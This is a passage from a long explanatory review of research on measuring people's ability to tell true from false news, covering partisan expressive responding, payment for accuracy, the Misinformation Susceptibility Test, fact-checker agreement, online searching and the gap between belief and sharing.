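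Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, cite this survey and ask whether the Democrats believed what they said. Some may have known that unemployment had fallen but been unwilling to credit a Republican president. Expressive responding means giving an answer to support one's side, whether or not one believes it.

Prior and colleagues explain that partisanship can also affect an answer before the person reports it. A Democrat might stop searching her memory as soon as she recalls something unflattering to Reagan. If she remembers nothing relevant, she might infer that unemployment must be high because a Republican is in the White House. In both cases she sincerely reports the answer she reached, but she may have had no belief about unemployment before taking the survey.

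Guesses like this can create the appearance of deep disagreement. Suppose 40 percent of each party know that unemployment fell and the other 60 percent have no idea. The survey has no "don't know" option, so they guess, and four out of five guess in their party's favour. The share of Republicans who say that unemployment fell is

40 + 0.8 × 60 = 88 percent

and the share of Democrats is

40 + 0.2 × 60 = 52 percent

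The parties appear 36 points apart, although equal numbers in each know the answer and nobody holds a settled false belief. If everyone who guessed had chosen "don't know" instead, the gap would have disappeared.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) report two experiments that offered small payments for both correct answers and "don't know" answers. These payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions about politics. The results also suggest that people often recognise when they don't know something. Bullock says in *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters’ Perception of the Facts?*, an article from Northwestern University's policy research institute, that with even slight encouragement to answer "I don't know", "the partisan gap collapses".

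Paying people both for correct answers and for saying "don't know" may also hide real beliefs. Someone who thinks unemployment probably rose, but isn't sure, may prefer the certain payment for "don't know" to the chance of being paid for a correct answer. That uncertain belief could still influence their vote.

### What happens when researchers pay for accuracy

Prior and colleagues tested the effect of paying respondents for correct answers in two nationally representative surveys about the economy. In 2004, they offered some of the 618 respondents $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, with 1,511 respondents, they offered a third of the sample $2 per correct answer and gave another third an unpaid appeal to answer as accurately as possible. They set time limits so people couldn't easily look up the answers. Both the money and the appeal significantly reduced partisan differences in the answers.

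Respondents had no "don't know" option, and some questions were very hard. Fewer than 3 percent estimated the poverty rate to within one percentage point. Many answers must have been guesses, so payment may have worked partly by making the guesses less partisan.

*Accuracy and social motivations* applied the same idea to news headlines, in four US experiments with 3,364 participants. Each participant saw 8 true and 8 false headlines, half of which suited each political side. The researchers offered one group 50 cents for 13 correct answers and $1 for 15. In the first experiment, payment raised the average number of correct answers from 10.4 to 11.0 and reduced partisan bias from 1.91 to 1.31. Partisan bias was the number of headlines a person accepted that suited their own side, minus the number they accepted that suited the other.

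Most of the change came from uncongenial true headlines, meaning those that people would have preferred not to believe. Participants accepted 38 percent of these without payment and 52 percent with it. Across all four experiments, payment raised belief in uncongenial true headlines by 0.47 standard deviations and in congenial ones by 0.17, but did not significantly change belief in false headlines of either kind.

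The study also reports that payment closed about half the gap in accuracy between conservatives and liberals. Without payment, liberals judged 10.93 headlines correctly and conservatives 9.26. Conservatives who could earn money judged 10.12 correctly. But this compares conservatives who were offered payment with liberals who were not, and payment also improved liberals' judgements, by 0.23 standard deviations compared with 0.40 for conservatives. The liberals' improvement converts to roughly half a headline, so if both groups were offered payment, liberals would still lead by about 1.3 headlines and the gap would shrink by only about a fifth.

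Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, suspected that paying people for accuracy would have less effect on their beliefs about claims they had never encountered. They wrote tweet-length summaries of 20 politically sensitive findings from academic journals and reversed half to make false claims. The first study had 350 participants and paid 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. The second had 402 participants and raised both amounts to $1.50.

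| Experiment | Claims | Payment | Fall in partisan bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy and social motivations*, experiment 1 | Published headlines | Up to $1 in total | 31% |
| *Accuracy and social motivations*, experiment 2 | Published headlines | Up to $1 in total | 27% |
| Stein and colleagues, study 1 | New claims | 10 cents per claim | 34% |
| Stein and colleagues, study 2 | New claims | $1.50 per claim | 22% |

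The two studies found similar reductions in bias, but the earlier study emphasised the third that disappeared, while Stein and colleagues emphasise the two thirds or more that remained. The figures don't show that people are more sincere about familiar headlines than about new claims. Raising the stakes fifteenfold didn't reduce the bias further, although the two studies recruited participants from different platforms. At the higher stakes, the remaining bias cost people an average of $7.20.

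Payment did improve discernment of the new claims. In the first study, it raised acceptance of uncongenial truths from 40 to 46.5 percent and lowered acceptance of congenial falsehoods from 52 to 42 percent. Averaged over both sides' claims, the gap between acceptance of true and false claims rose from about 15 to 23 percentage points.

In a third study, with 592 participants, Stein and colleagues tested whether people use their politics only to settle cases they are unsure about. Participants earned nothing and lost nothing by answering "false". If a correct "true" earns *a* dollars and a mistaken "true" costs *b* dollars, a person who wants to maximise their earnings should answer "true" only when they think the chance that the claim is true is greater than

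*b*/(*a* + *b*)

Under the lenient rule, with a gain of $1.50 and a loss of $0.50, a bet breaks even at a 25 percent chance of winning; under the stricter rule, which reverses those amounts, it breaks even at 75 percent. Compared with no payment, the lenient rule reduced partisan bias by 27 percent for true claims and 36 percent for false ones, and the stricter rule reduced it by 39 and 44 percent. The stricter rule should have removed most of the bias if partisan answers were mostly hesitant guesses. Some of the bias may therefore have come from such guesses, but most of it seems to have come from beliefs that people were willing to bet on.

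### Sincerity, effort or the answer that earns the money

When payment improves people's answers, they may be reporting beliefs they would otherwise have concealed, in which case ordinary surveys underestimate their discernment. They may also be thinking harder. An unpaid survey may then be a better guide to everyday judgements, since people aren't normally paid to read the news carefully. Or they may be saying what they expect the researcher to count as true, in which case the paid score overstates their discernment.

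Greater sincerity would explain why people are more willing to accept truths that flatter the other side when they are paid. It explains less well why payment did not reduce belief in false headlines that favored participants' own side in *Accuracy and social motivations*. People who had endorsed flattering stories just to cheer for their party should have stopped when it cost them money. Stein and colleagues did find that payment reduced belief in such falsehoods, but few of their participants could have known the research behind the claims, so they had little knowledge to conceal.

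The evidence for greater effort is modest. Participants in *Accuracy and social motivations* spent slightly longer on each headline (0.16 standard deviations) when they could earn money. Prior and colleagues report median screen times of 9 seconds without a treatment, 30 seconds with payment and 22 seconds with the appeal. But the screens with longer times also had longer instructions, so the times don't show how hard people worked on the questions. The network meta-analysis in the previous section found that payment improves discrimination without shifting the cut-off, which fits greater effort but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

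*Closing the Motivation Gap*, the experiment on out-of-context news posts, separates payment for effort from payment for correct answers. The researchers first taught US participants to trace a picture's origin with a reverse image search, then had them judge four posts. Some participants could earn $1 for each post they searched, and others $1 for each post they judged correctly. Other groups could earn a profile badge instead of money, and one group got the lesson but no reward.

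Paying participants to search raised discernment by 0.30 points on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with the lesson alone (p = 0.035). Paying them for correct answers had no clear immediate effect. This suggests that people needed an incentive to look for evidence rather than to answer honestly. But the posts covered varied topics, so participants may have had little partisan motive to misreport their beliefs.

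A week later, when no rewards were offered, the pattern had reversed. The groups that had earned money or badges for correct answers scored about a quarter of a point higher than the group without rewards, while the advantage from paying people to search had faded. The researchers suggest that rewards for correct answers build lasting skill, but memory is a simpler explanation, because four of the six posts in the later test were repeats and those groups had already learned from their rewards which of their answers were right. Results for the two new posts alone would be a better test of skill.

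Tailored answers are hardest to rule out when participants know who decides what is correct. In *Accuracy and social motivations*, the instructions said that the correct answers came from non-partisan fact-checkers. A conservative who distrusts fact-checkers could still guess that they would approve a story from the Associated Press, and earn the money without believing the story. Such guesses would explain why people accept more uncongenial true news when paid, since much of it comes from well-known outlets. In one experiment, the researchers removed the outlets' names from some participants' headlines. The effects of payment looked smaller without the names, but the experiment was too small to tell whether this was due to chance.

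The researchers' main argument against tailoring comes from their last experiment, which included an unpaid appeal telling participants that most people value accuracy and that sharing inaccurate content can harm a person's reputation. Belief in uncongenial true headlines rose from 35 percent to 44 percent with the appeal and to 49 percent with payment. Few participants in the project said they had given answers they didn't believe in order to earn money. These results make it unlikely that tailoring explains the whole effect. But the appeal also promised participants feedback on their accuracy, which is another reason to give the answer a fact-checker would want, and people may not admit to answering insincerely.

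Stein and colleagues point out that tailoring would make partisans appear to agree more than they do, so they treat the disagreement that remains when people are paid as a minimum. Expressive responding makes disagreement in unpaid surveys appear larger than it is. If these were the only two distortions, the real difference in beliefs would lie between the paid and unpaid results. For the headlines and new claims above, at least two thirds of the measured bias would then be sincere. Extra effort complicates the estimate because it can change what people believe while they are answering.

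A further experiment could distinguish the explanations more directly. Researchers could make some unpaid participants spend as long on each headline as paid participants do, to measure how much of the gain comes from time alone. They could also tell some paid participants that fact-checkers decide which answers are correct, and tell others that a news outlet on their own political side decides. Answers should differ between these two groups only if participants tailor them to the judge.

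## How the choice of claims shapes the score

A person's score also depends on which claims they judge. Suppose someone takes two tests, each with 20 true and 20 false claims. One test combines famous truths, such as Britain's departure from the European Union, with absurd falsehoods, such as a government plot to spread disease through the airwaves. The other contains only obscure claims, on subjects such as hotel toiletries or royal appointments in Morocco.

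| Claims | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Difference score | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous truths and absurd falsehoods | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.90 | 3.29 |
| Obscure claims of both kinds | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

A researcher could give her almost any score between 0.10 and 0.90 by mixing the two sets in different proportions, so neither result is her "real" level of discernment. Signal detection theory doesn't solve this problem, because d′ separates her ability from her cut-off but not from the difficulty of the claims.

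The choice of claims matters less when researchers compare two groups that judged the same claims. But a very easy set leaves no room for a lesson to improve scores, and one group may know more about the topics the researchers picked.

### Where the claims come from

Studies usually use fact-checked false headlines, so their results apply only to falsehoods that somebody thought worth checking, and most false stories are never checked. The true headlines usually come from mainstream outlets, so participants may do well just by recognising the style of mainstream news.

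Pretested sets that balance pro-Democratic and pro-Republican headlines allow a fair comparison of the two parties' supporters, but the balance is artificial. If one party's supporters encounter more convincing falsehoods in daily life, a balanced set won't show it. The average score also depends on how hard the chosen headlines are to judge.

Some researchers write the claims themselves. Kruger, Howe and Saletta (2026), in *Follow-up discernment study appendix for “Monitoring misinformation, building discernment”*, made ten true and ten false posts that looked like news shared on Facebook. They tested 56 Australians who had helped monitor misinformation during the 2025 federal election and 132 who had not. The posts covered a range of topics so that the monitors couldn't rely on remembering election claims. The monitors judged 73.8 percent of the posts correctly and the others 67.5 percent.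 The monitors were younger and better educated, and the gap remained after adjustment for these differences, but people weren't randomly assigned to monitoring. Purpose-built posts let researchers test how people judge claims they have never seen, but the results extend to real news only if the posts resemble it in the ways that affect people's judgments.

In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested people on recent news. Each day, they picked the most popular recent article from each of five groups of websites: liberal and conservative mainstream outlets, and low-quality outlets that were liberal, conservative or of no clear leaning. In most of their experiments, participants judged the articles within two or three days of publication, when people are most likely to come across them and fact-checking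 sites often haven't responded yet. The results apply to popular US news from late 2019 to late 2021.

Fresh articles take a lot of work to classify, so studies use few of them. One of Aslett and colleagues' experiments collected 2,275 judgements of false articles, but these covered only 13 articles. More participants would not have made those 13 more representative. The researchers allowed for this in their margins of error by treating judgements of the same article as related.

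### Half true, half false

Half the claims in a typical test are false, even though almost everything in a typical feed is true. Using fresh news doesn't remove this difference. In one batch of 155 articles, fact-checkers hired by Aslett and colleagues judged 37 (24 percent) to be false or misleading. That share is far higher than in ordinary news consumption because three of the five groups of websites sampled were low-quality outlets.

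There is a good practical reason for equal numbers. Suppose a participant would accept 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones in the long run. With 10 claims of each kind, her difference score has a standard error of

√(0.16/10 + 0.16/10) = 0.18

With 19 true claims and 1 false one, the standard error is

√(0.16/19 + 0.16/1) = 0.41

so a realistic mix would make a short test more than twice as imprecise.

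If people keep the same cut-off, changing the mix of true and false claims won't change their difference score or AUC on average, but it will change the percentage of answers they get right. The credulous person from the signal detection examples, who got 72.5 percent right in a balanced test before his lesson, would get about 93 percent right in a feed where 5 percent of the claims are false.

People may adjust their cut-off for calling a claim true to suit the mix of claims. A reader who realises that half the headlines in a test are false should be much more suspicious than at home, where fewer headlines are false. Researchers should be especially careful about generalising from a lean towards "true" or "false" in a balanced test.

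Maertens, Götz and colleagues wrote in *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* (2023) that researchers did not know how the ratio of true to false items affects results. Comparing published studies can't isolate the ratio's effect, because studies with different ratios also use different headlines. An experiment could isolate it by mixing the same few headlines with mostly true ones for some participants and mostly false ones for others, then comparing the two groups' answers to the shared headlines.

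### The Misinformation Susceptibility Test

The Misinformation Susceptibility Test, or MIST, is a standard set of headlines meant to make studies comparable. To create it, Maertens and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, generate thousands of false headlines based on examples from conspiracy-theory questionnaires and sets of deceptive headlines. They took real headlines from sources that a media-rating site had scored as highly factual and minimally biased, such as Reuters, the Associated Press and Pew Research.

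Discarding duplicates and irrelevant items left 413 headlines. Four experts classified each as real or fake, and the team kept the 289 on which at least three experts agreed with the answer key. Three reviewers then cut these to 100, and 409 US adults sorted the 100 into real and fake. The team used the answers to remove headlines that did not fit with the others, and chose the final items with item response theory, which models the chance of a correct answer as

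*P* = 0.5 + 0.5/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the person's ability to spot that kind of headline, measured in standard deviations from the average, and 0.5 is the chance of guessing correctly. The difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a person is right 75 percent of the time. The discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises around that point.

A real headline about young Americans worrying most about global warming has an *a* of 8.59 and a *b* of −0.60. Someone one standard deviation below average would get it right 52 percent of the time, and an average person would almost always get it right. For a false headline linking eye colour to intelligence, with an *a* of 2.00 and a *b* of −0.55, the figures are 64 and 88 percent, so the global warming headline better distinguishes between people at these two levels.

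The full version, the MIST-20, has ten real and ten false headlines and takes about two minutes. The MIST-8 has four of each. Both produce five scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Veracity discernment | All headlines classified correctly |
| Real news detection | Real headlines classified correctly |
| Fake news detection | False headlines classified correctly |
| Distrust | A lean towards answering "fake" |
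| Naivety | A lean towards answering "real" |

If *H* and *F* are the shares of real and false headlines that a person calls real, veracity discernment on the MIST-20 is

10*H* + 10(1 − *F*) = 10 + 10(*H* − *F*)

This is the difference score on another scale. The US median of 14 corresponds to a difference score of 0.4, and someone who calls everything fake gets 10. The other scores help reveal such patterns. When 421 US players of Bad News took the MIST-8 before and after the game, they classified 0.28 more false headlines correctly and 0.17 fewer real ones. Overall discernment rose by 0.11, which was not statistically significant, while distrust increased.

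The MIST-20 is reliable enough for comparing groups. Its internal consistency, which is 1 for a test without measurement error, was 0.79 in the first sample and between 0.70 and 0.81 in four later ones. The MIST-8's was lower, at 0.55 to 0.62. When 225 people retook the MIST-20 after eight or nine months, their two scores correlated at 0.58.

The test is imprecise for individuals. Scores in the first sample had a standard deviation of 3.35, which gives a typical measurement error of 3.35 × √(1 − 0.79), or about 1.5 points. Maertens told Scientific American, in *How Susceptible Are You to Misinformation?*, that someone who scores 18 out of 20 could be as resilient as someone who scores 20.

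The evidence on validity is mixed. MIST-20 scores correlated at 0.58 with the COVID-19 headline test described at the start, and at 0.50 with a test of deceptive social media posts. But they correlated at only 0.26 with the posts used to evaluate Go Viral!, where the team had predicted at least 0.50. Even at 0.58, two tests meant to measure the same skill share only about a third of their variance. Measurement error accounts for some of the rest, but people who are good at judging one set of claims may well be mediocre at judging another. A second statistical method grouped the 100 headlines by subject as well as veracity, separating political polls from other real news, and government conspiracies from false claims about science and left-wingers.

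Magda Osman, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the study, raised two objections in the same Scientific American article. Her first was to a supposedly true headline about Democrats supporting federal science spending more than Republicans do. Readers can't tell whether it refers to voters or members of Congress, and Republicans in Congress have sometimes outspent Democrats on certain kinds of research. Her second was that the test doesn't separate topics, although young people might be worse than their parents at judging claims about sexual health and better at judging claims about climate change.

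The second objection affects the test's best-known result. The polling firm YouGov gave the MIST-20 to 1,516 US adults. Those under 45 averaged 12 correct answers, and older people averaged 15. But the headlines date from before April 2020, when the youngest respondents were about 15. Younger adults may be worse at judging news, or they may know less about the news of that period.

YouGov's respondents correctly classified about 65 percent of the 20 headlines in the *misinformation susceptibility test*. The University of Cambridge's announcement presented this as Americans being able to tell real headlines from fake ones two-thirds of the time. That overstates the result, because the team chose the headlines for how well they distinguish people who are good at the task from people who are not, not as a representative sample of the news.

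The two kinds of headline also differ in style. Seven of the ten real ones report what people think, on subjects such as legal marijuana or the European Union, and none of the false ones do. Someone who called every headline about public opinion real and everything else fake would score 17, the 75th percentile in the United States. People could therefore get a good score without judging veracity, though there is no evidence that they use this rule.

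### Wording and answer scales

Researchers use different answer scales and different question wordings, asking whether headlines are accurate, reliable, trustworthy, manipulative or real. In *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*, Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues (2022) tested how much these differences matter by randomly assigning 2,622 US participants to eight combinations of wording and scale, all with the MIST-20 headlines.

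Average scores were similar in seven of the eight groups. The eighth group, who chose between "real" and "fake", scored higher on overall discernment and on real news, but not on false news. The scoring may explain part of this difference. Someone who rates a true headline 5 out of 7 gets two thirds of a point, whereas someone who feels the same way but must choose between "real" and "fake" would probably get a full point.

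Groups can have similar average scores even if the questions measure different things in each group. Roozenbeek and colleagues also checked whether answers to the different headlines were related in the same way in each group. The MIST-20 failed even the weakest version of this check, for both wording and answer scales. The MIST-8 passed the weakest version for wording and a stricter one for scales. Roozenbeek and colleagues call the differences minor, which seems fair for group averages, except with the two-answer format. The word "consistent" in their title is too strong for the full MIST-20.

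The choice of claims may also affect who appears discerning. In this study, actively open-minded thinking correlated with discernment at 0.43. Performance on reasoning puzzles correlated at 0.15, about half what Hubeny and colleagues found with other claims. The puzzle test had three questions, so measurement error may explain part of the gap.

Asking people whether headlines were manipulative gave much the same scores as asking whether they were accurate, but that may be because the false headlines in the MIST sound manipulative and most of the real ones sound dull. The two questions should give different results for headlines that are accurate but misleading.

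### Accurate but misleading

In early 2021, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that "a healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and that health officials were investigating. The headline was accurate, but readers could easily conclude that the vaccine had killed the doctor, which nobody had established. In a discernment test, a participant who calls the headline accurate gets credit even if she now believes that the vaccine often kills healthy people, while one who calls it inaccurate because she notices the misleading implication loses a point.

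Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how much such stories matter. In experiments with 18,725 participants in total, they measured how headlines from 130 vaccine stories changed people's intentions to get vaccinated. They combined the results with other people's ratings of the headlines and machine learning to predict the effects of 13,206 vaccine-related links shared on Facebook from January to March 2021. Finally, they weighted each predicted effect by the number of views. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* gives the main results:

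| Links | Views | Estimated change in vaccination intentions per US Facebook user |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by fact-checkers as misinformation | 8.7 million | −0.05 percentage points |
| Unflagged but sceptical of vaccines | Hundreds of millions | −2.28 percentage points |

Flagged links did more damage per view, but they received only 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links. The *Tribune* story alone received more than six times as many views as all the flagged links combined.

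These totals are a model's predictions about intentions to vaccinate, not actual vaccinations. Unflagged content also isn't necessarily accurate, since fact-checkers miss many false stories. The 46-fold difference therefore compares the content fact-checkers flagged with all the sceptical content they didn't, only part of which was true. Even so, a researcher who took all her false headlines from fact-checkers' lists would have tested people on a tiny part of the vaccine content that Facebook users saw.

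There is a similar case in election news. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes Allen on the most popular Facebook story before the 2020 US election, a report that military ballots found in the trash were mostly votes for Donald Trump. The headline left out that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

One response is to measure separately how well people recognize misleading content. In *Misleading But Not Fake*, Maertens, Said and colleagues (2023) developed a test of whether people can distinguish misleading from neutral content, using three samples of about 500 people each. They found that susceptibility to misleading content and to false content are related but psychologically different. Someone who scores well on a true-or-false test may therefore still miss a misleading story.

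A simpler response is to ask participants about the implication as well as the headline. After judging the *Tribune* headline, they could judge the claim that COVID-19 vaccines often kill healthy people, which fact-checkers can check. The two answers together would identify people who accept the facts without drawing the wrong conclusion.

### Who decides what is true?

Critics of discernment research object that fact-checkers choose what to check and sometimes disagree about the answer. Aslett and colleagues had professional fact-checkers from national news organisations, usually five per article, rate each article as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

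κ = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two fact-checkers would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.42 means that they agree 71 percent of the time. Aslett and colleagues call this level of agreement quite low, though slightly higher than in comparable studies. Their fact-checkers had an unusually hard job because they were judging new stories, many from dubious outlets, and had an option for undecided cases.

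Wrong labels distort scores in a predictable way. Suppose a share *e* of the claims labelled true are really false, and the same share of those labelled false are really true. If the mislabelled claims are otherwise typical, then

measured difference score = (1 − 2*e*) × actual difference score

If 10 percent of the claims were randomly mislabelled, an actual score of 0.60 would appear as 0.48. These errors make everyone look less discerning. Errors that favour one political side are worse, because they make the other side's supporters look less discerning than they are.

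Using a panel of fact-checkers reduces the number of mislabeled claims. If five fact-checkers are each right 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right 94 percent of the time. The gain is smaller if they tend to make the same mistakes. Aslett and colleagues used the most common verdict, then repeated their analysis using only false articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind. The effects on false articles stayed in the same direction in the four experiments they rechecked, but two were no longer significant on the measure in which participants classified articles as true, false or undetermined.

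Comparing fact-checkers' verdicts with other people's is another safeguard. Soprano (2023), in *In Crowd Veritas*, collected thousands of truthfulness judgements online from paid non-experts and found that they often matched the experts'. This agreement makes it less likely that the verdicts are peculiar to one profession, although a crowd can share an expert's mistake. Soprano also argues that a single scale can't capture the differences between imprecise, inaccurate and completely false statements.

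The veracity of real posts is often contested or depends on context, so Kruger and colleagues wrote their own posts with unambiguous answers. But researchers learn little from such posts about how people handle contested claims, which cause much of the disagreement outside the laboratory.

### When people can look things up

In most discernment tests, participants judge a headline using only what they already know. Aslett and colleagues studied what happens when people search online first, as many media literacy guides recommend. In two of their five experiments, they randomly assigned some participants to search and compared them with others who were not told to. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of judgements that were "true".

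| Experiment | False articles | True articles | Change in difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Before and after, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. Before and after, same articles months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. Before and after, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, search required | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

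Searching increased belief in false articles in every experiment. In the second, 17.6 percent of people who had correctly rejected a false article called it true after searching, while 5.8 percent of those who had believed it changed their answer to false. This is strong evidence against the assumption that looking something up protects people from misinformation.

The effect on discernment is much less clear. The last column, calculated by subtraction with no margin of error computed, is positive when separate groups judged the articles and negative when the same people judged them twice. The before-and-after experiments had no group that judged an article again without searching, so some of the change may come from judging it a second time.

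The choice of true articles can reverse the result. In the third experiment, searching raised belief in true articles from low-quality outlets by 11.5 points but had no detectable effect on belief in those from mainstream outlets, which most people already believed. Searching would have raised the difference score by about 5 points if all the true articles had come from low-quality outlets, but lowered it by nearly 7 if they had all come from mainstream outlets.

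To find out why searching misled people, Aslett and colleagues recorded the Google results that participants saw in the fifth experiment. Among people who searched about a false article, 38 percent saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15 percent for true articles. Belief in false articles rose mainly among people whose results included unreliable sites. Those who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched.

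Search terms made a large difference to the results. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63 percent returned an unreliable site, while none that used "famine" without "engineered" before it did. Reliable outlets rarely use the phrase, so people who copied it mostly found others repeating the story. This comparison doesn't prove that bad results caused the false beliefs, because people who choose different search terms may differ in other ways.

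Searching can also make misinformation seem less credible. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 participants watched misleading videos and then searched for information about them. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The difference can't be due to the subject alone, since Aslett and colleagues found that searching increased belief in false COVID-19 articles too. The videos may have made claims that reliable sites had already answered, or participants may have used better search terms. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to record what people find when they search for each claim, and treat those results as part of the test.

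## Sharing and clicking as signs of belief

Social media companies record what their users click and share, but they rarely ask what those users believe. Inferring that thousands of people believe a story because thousands shared it assumes that people engage with what they believe. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies media effects, told Penn State that he once held a similar view: "I had assumed that if someone shared something, they read and thought about it". He also assumed that they supported it.

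There is good evidence for the weak form of this inference, which is that people are more likely to share a story if they believe it. In the first two studies in *Why do people spread false information online*, belief that the stories were true was the strongest predictor of how likely people said they were to share them.

The strong form is that most people who share a story believe it. This can be false even when the weak form is true. Suppose 1,000 people see a false headline and 200 of them believe it. If 30 percent of the believers share it and 10 percent of the others do, believers are three times as likely to share. But 60 believers and 80 others share it, so most of the sharers don't believe it. In general,

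share of sharers who believe = *bp*/(*bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*)

where *b* is the share of the audience who believe the story, *p* is the chance that a believer shares it and *q* is the chance that anyone else does. If few people believe a story, its sharers will be mostly believers only if *p* is many times larger than *q*. The same formula applies to clicks.

### The gap between judging and sharing

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, compared what people judge accurate with what they would share. They showed about 1,000 US participants 36 real headlines, half true and half false, with half favouring each party. The researchers randomly assigned participants to say either whether each headline was accurate or whether they would consider sharing it. They recruited only people who had a Facebook or Twitter account and would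 consider sharing political content, so the results don't describe the general public.

| Difference in "yes" answers | Accuracy question | Sharing question |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines minus false ones | 55.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Congenial headlines minus uncongenial ones | 10.1 points | 19.3 points |

Veracity made a large difference to what participants called accurate but hardly affected what they would share. Politics mattered more for sharing.

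One false headline claimed that police had arrested over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 15.7 percent of Republicans rated it accurate, but 51.1 percent said they would consider sharing it. Different people answered the two questions, but the researchers assigned them at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs. Even if every Republican who would have called the headline accurate also wanted to share it, they would make up at most 15.7/51.1, or 31 percent, of the willing sharers. For all the false headlines that suited participants' politics, the figures were 18.2 and 37.4 percent, so at most 49 percent of the willingness to share came from people who would have called the headline accurate. We therefore can't infer that someone willing to share one of these headlines believes it.

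The contrast between 55.9 and 5.9 points still makes people seem to care less about truth than they do. Calling a true headline inaccurate is a mistake, but people may choose not to share one simply because they find it dull. Someone who shares one true headline in ten and no false ones has a sharing discernment of only 0.1. The large share of false headlines that people are willing to share is better evidence of a problem than the small difference between true and false ones.

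Part of the gap also comes from the wording of the questions. Pennycook and colleagues asked people whether a claim was accurate "to the best of your knowledge", but whether they "would consider" sharing a story. People would consider sharing more stories than they would actually share. Bell and Buchner (2024, *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*) tested each wording with both the accuracy and the sharing question in three experiments, two in Germany and one in Britain, with 1,656 participants in total.

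Changing the wording of the accuracy question made no detectable difference to discernment. But participants were 0.48 to 0.88 standard deviations more discerning about sharing when asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, they would share the claim. The published test statistics imply that using this wording for both questions removed roughly 40 to 55 percent of the gap. Bell and Buchner see the new wording as a cue to think about accuracy, but it also replaced "story" with "claim", so the experiments can't show which words mattered.

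### Inattention, confusion or preference?

Pennycook and colleagues consider three reasons why people share false news. They may be confused and think it is true. They may care more about something other than accuracy, such as helping their side or amusing their friends. Or they may care about accuracy and be able to recognise that the news is false, but not think about accuracy while deciding what to share. Only the first reason fits the idea that people share what they believe.

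Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, describe a model of the third possibility. For a false headline that suits the reader's politics, a simple version is

value of sharing = *a*₂*β*₂ − *a*₁*β*₁

Here *β*₁ is how much she dislikes sharing falsehoods and *β*₂ is how much she likes sharing news that helps her side. Each *a* is 1 if she is thinking about that consideration and 0 if she isn't. Suppose *β*₁ is 3 and *β*₂ is 2. If she thinks about both, the value is 2 − 3 = −1, and she is unlikely to share the headline. If she thinks only about politics, the value is 2 and she probably shares it, even though accuracy matters more to her. In this model, a reminder about accuracy changes what she thinks about without changing what she values. Pennycook and Rand argue that social media draws attention away from accuracy by mixing news with family photos and showing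 how many people liked each post.

To estimate how much each reason contributes, Pennycook and colleagues ran another experiment with 710 people. They based the main analysis on the 398 who said they would ever consider sharing political content. A control group said how likely they were to share each of 24 headlines. The other group rated each headline's accuracy immediately before answering the same question. Let *C* be the share of false headlines that the control group would share, *T* the share that the other group would share, and *r* the fraction of the latter that participants had rated accurate. Then

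inattention = (*C* − *T*)/*C*

confusion = *r* × *T*/*C*

preference = (1 − *r*) × *T*/*C*

| Reason for sharing false headlines | Share of the control group's sharing | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | 51.2% | 38.4 to 62.0% |
| Confusion | 33.1% | 25.1 to 42.4% |
| Preference | 15.8% | 11.1 to 21.5% |

For every 100 false headlines that the control group would share, a group of the same size that judged accuracy first would share about 49. Of those 49, it would have rated 33 accurate and 16 inaccurate.

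These percentages are tentative, partly because the researchers devised this analysis after the experiment, although they got similar results from both rounds of participants. The difference between inattention and confusion was also not statistically significant (p = 0.098), so the experiment doesn't establish that inattention is the main reason.

A more serious problem is that the formula attributes to inattention every share that the accuracy question prevents. Someone who has just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to say they would share it. On Facebook, where nobody asks whether it is true, they might share it knowing it is false. The formula would wrongly attribute that share to inattention instead of preference.

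The estimate for confusion could also be wrong, because someone who wants to share a flattering story may call it accurate to justify doing so. In addition, all the false headlines in the experiment were political stories that Snopes had debunked, and more plausible falsehoods would probably produce more confusion.

Better evidence for inattention comes from experiments with a subtler reminder. Participants first rate the accuracy of a single non-political headline, supposedly for another study, and then say which other headlines they would share. They therefore have less reason to worry about contradicting themselves. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread* reports that such reminders reduced sharing most for the headlines that people found least plausible, with an average correlation of 0.77 across 15 experiments. This pattern would be unlikely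 if reminders just made people reluctant to share anything, but it doesn't rule out concern about looking foolish, which would also be greatest for implausible headlines.

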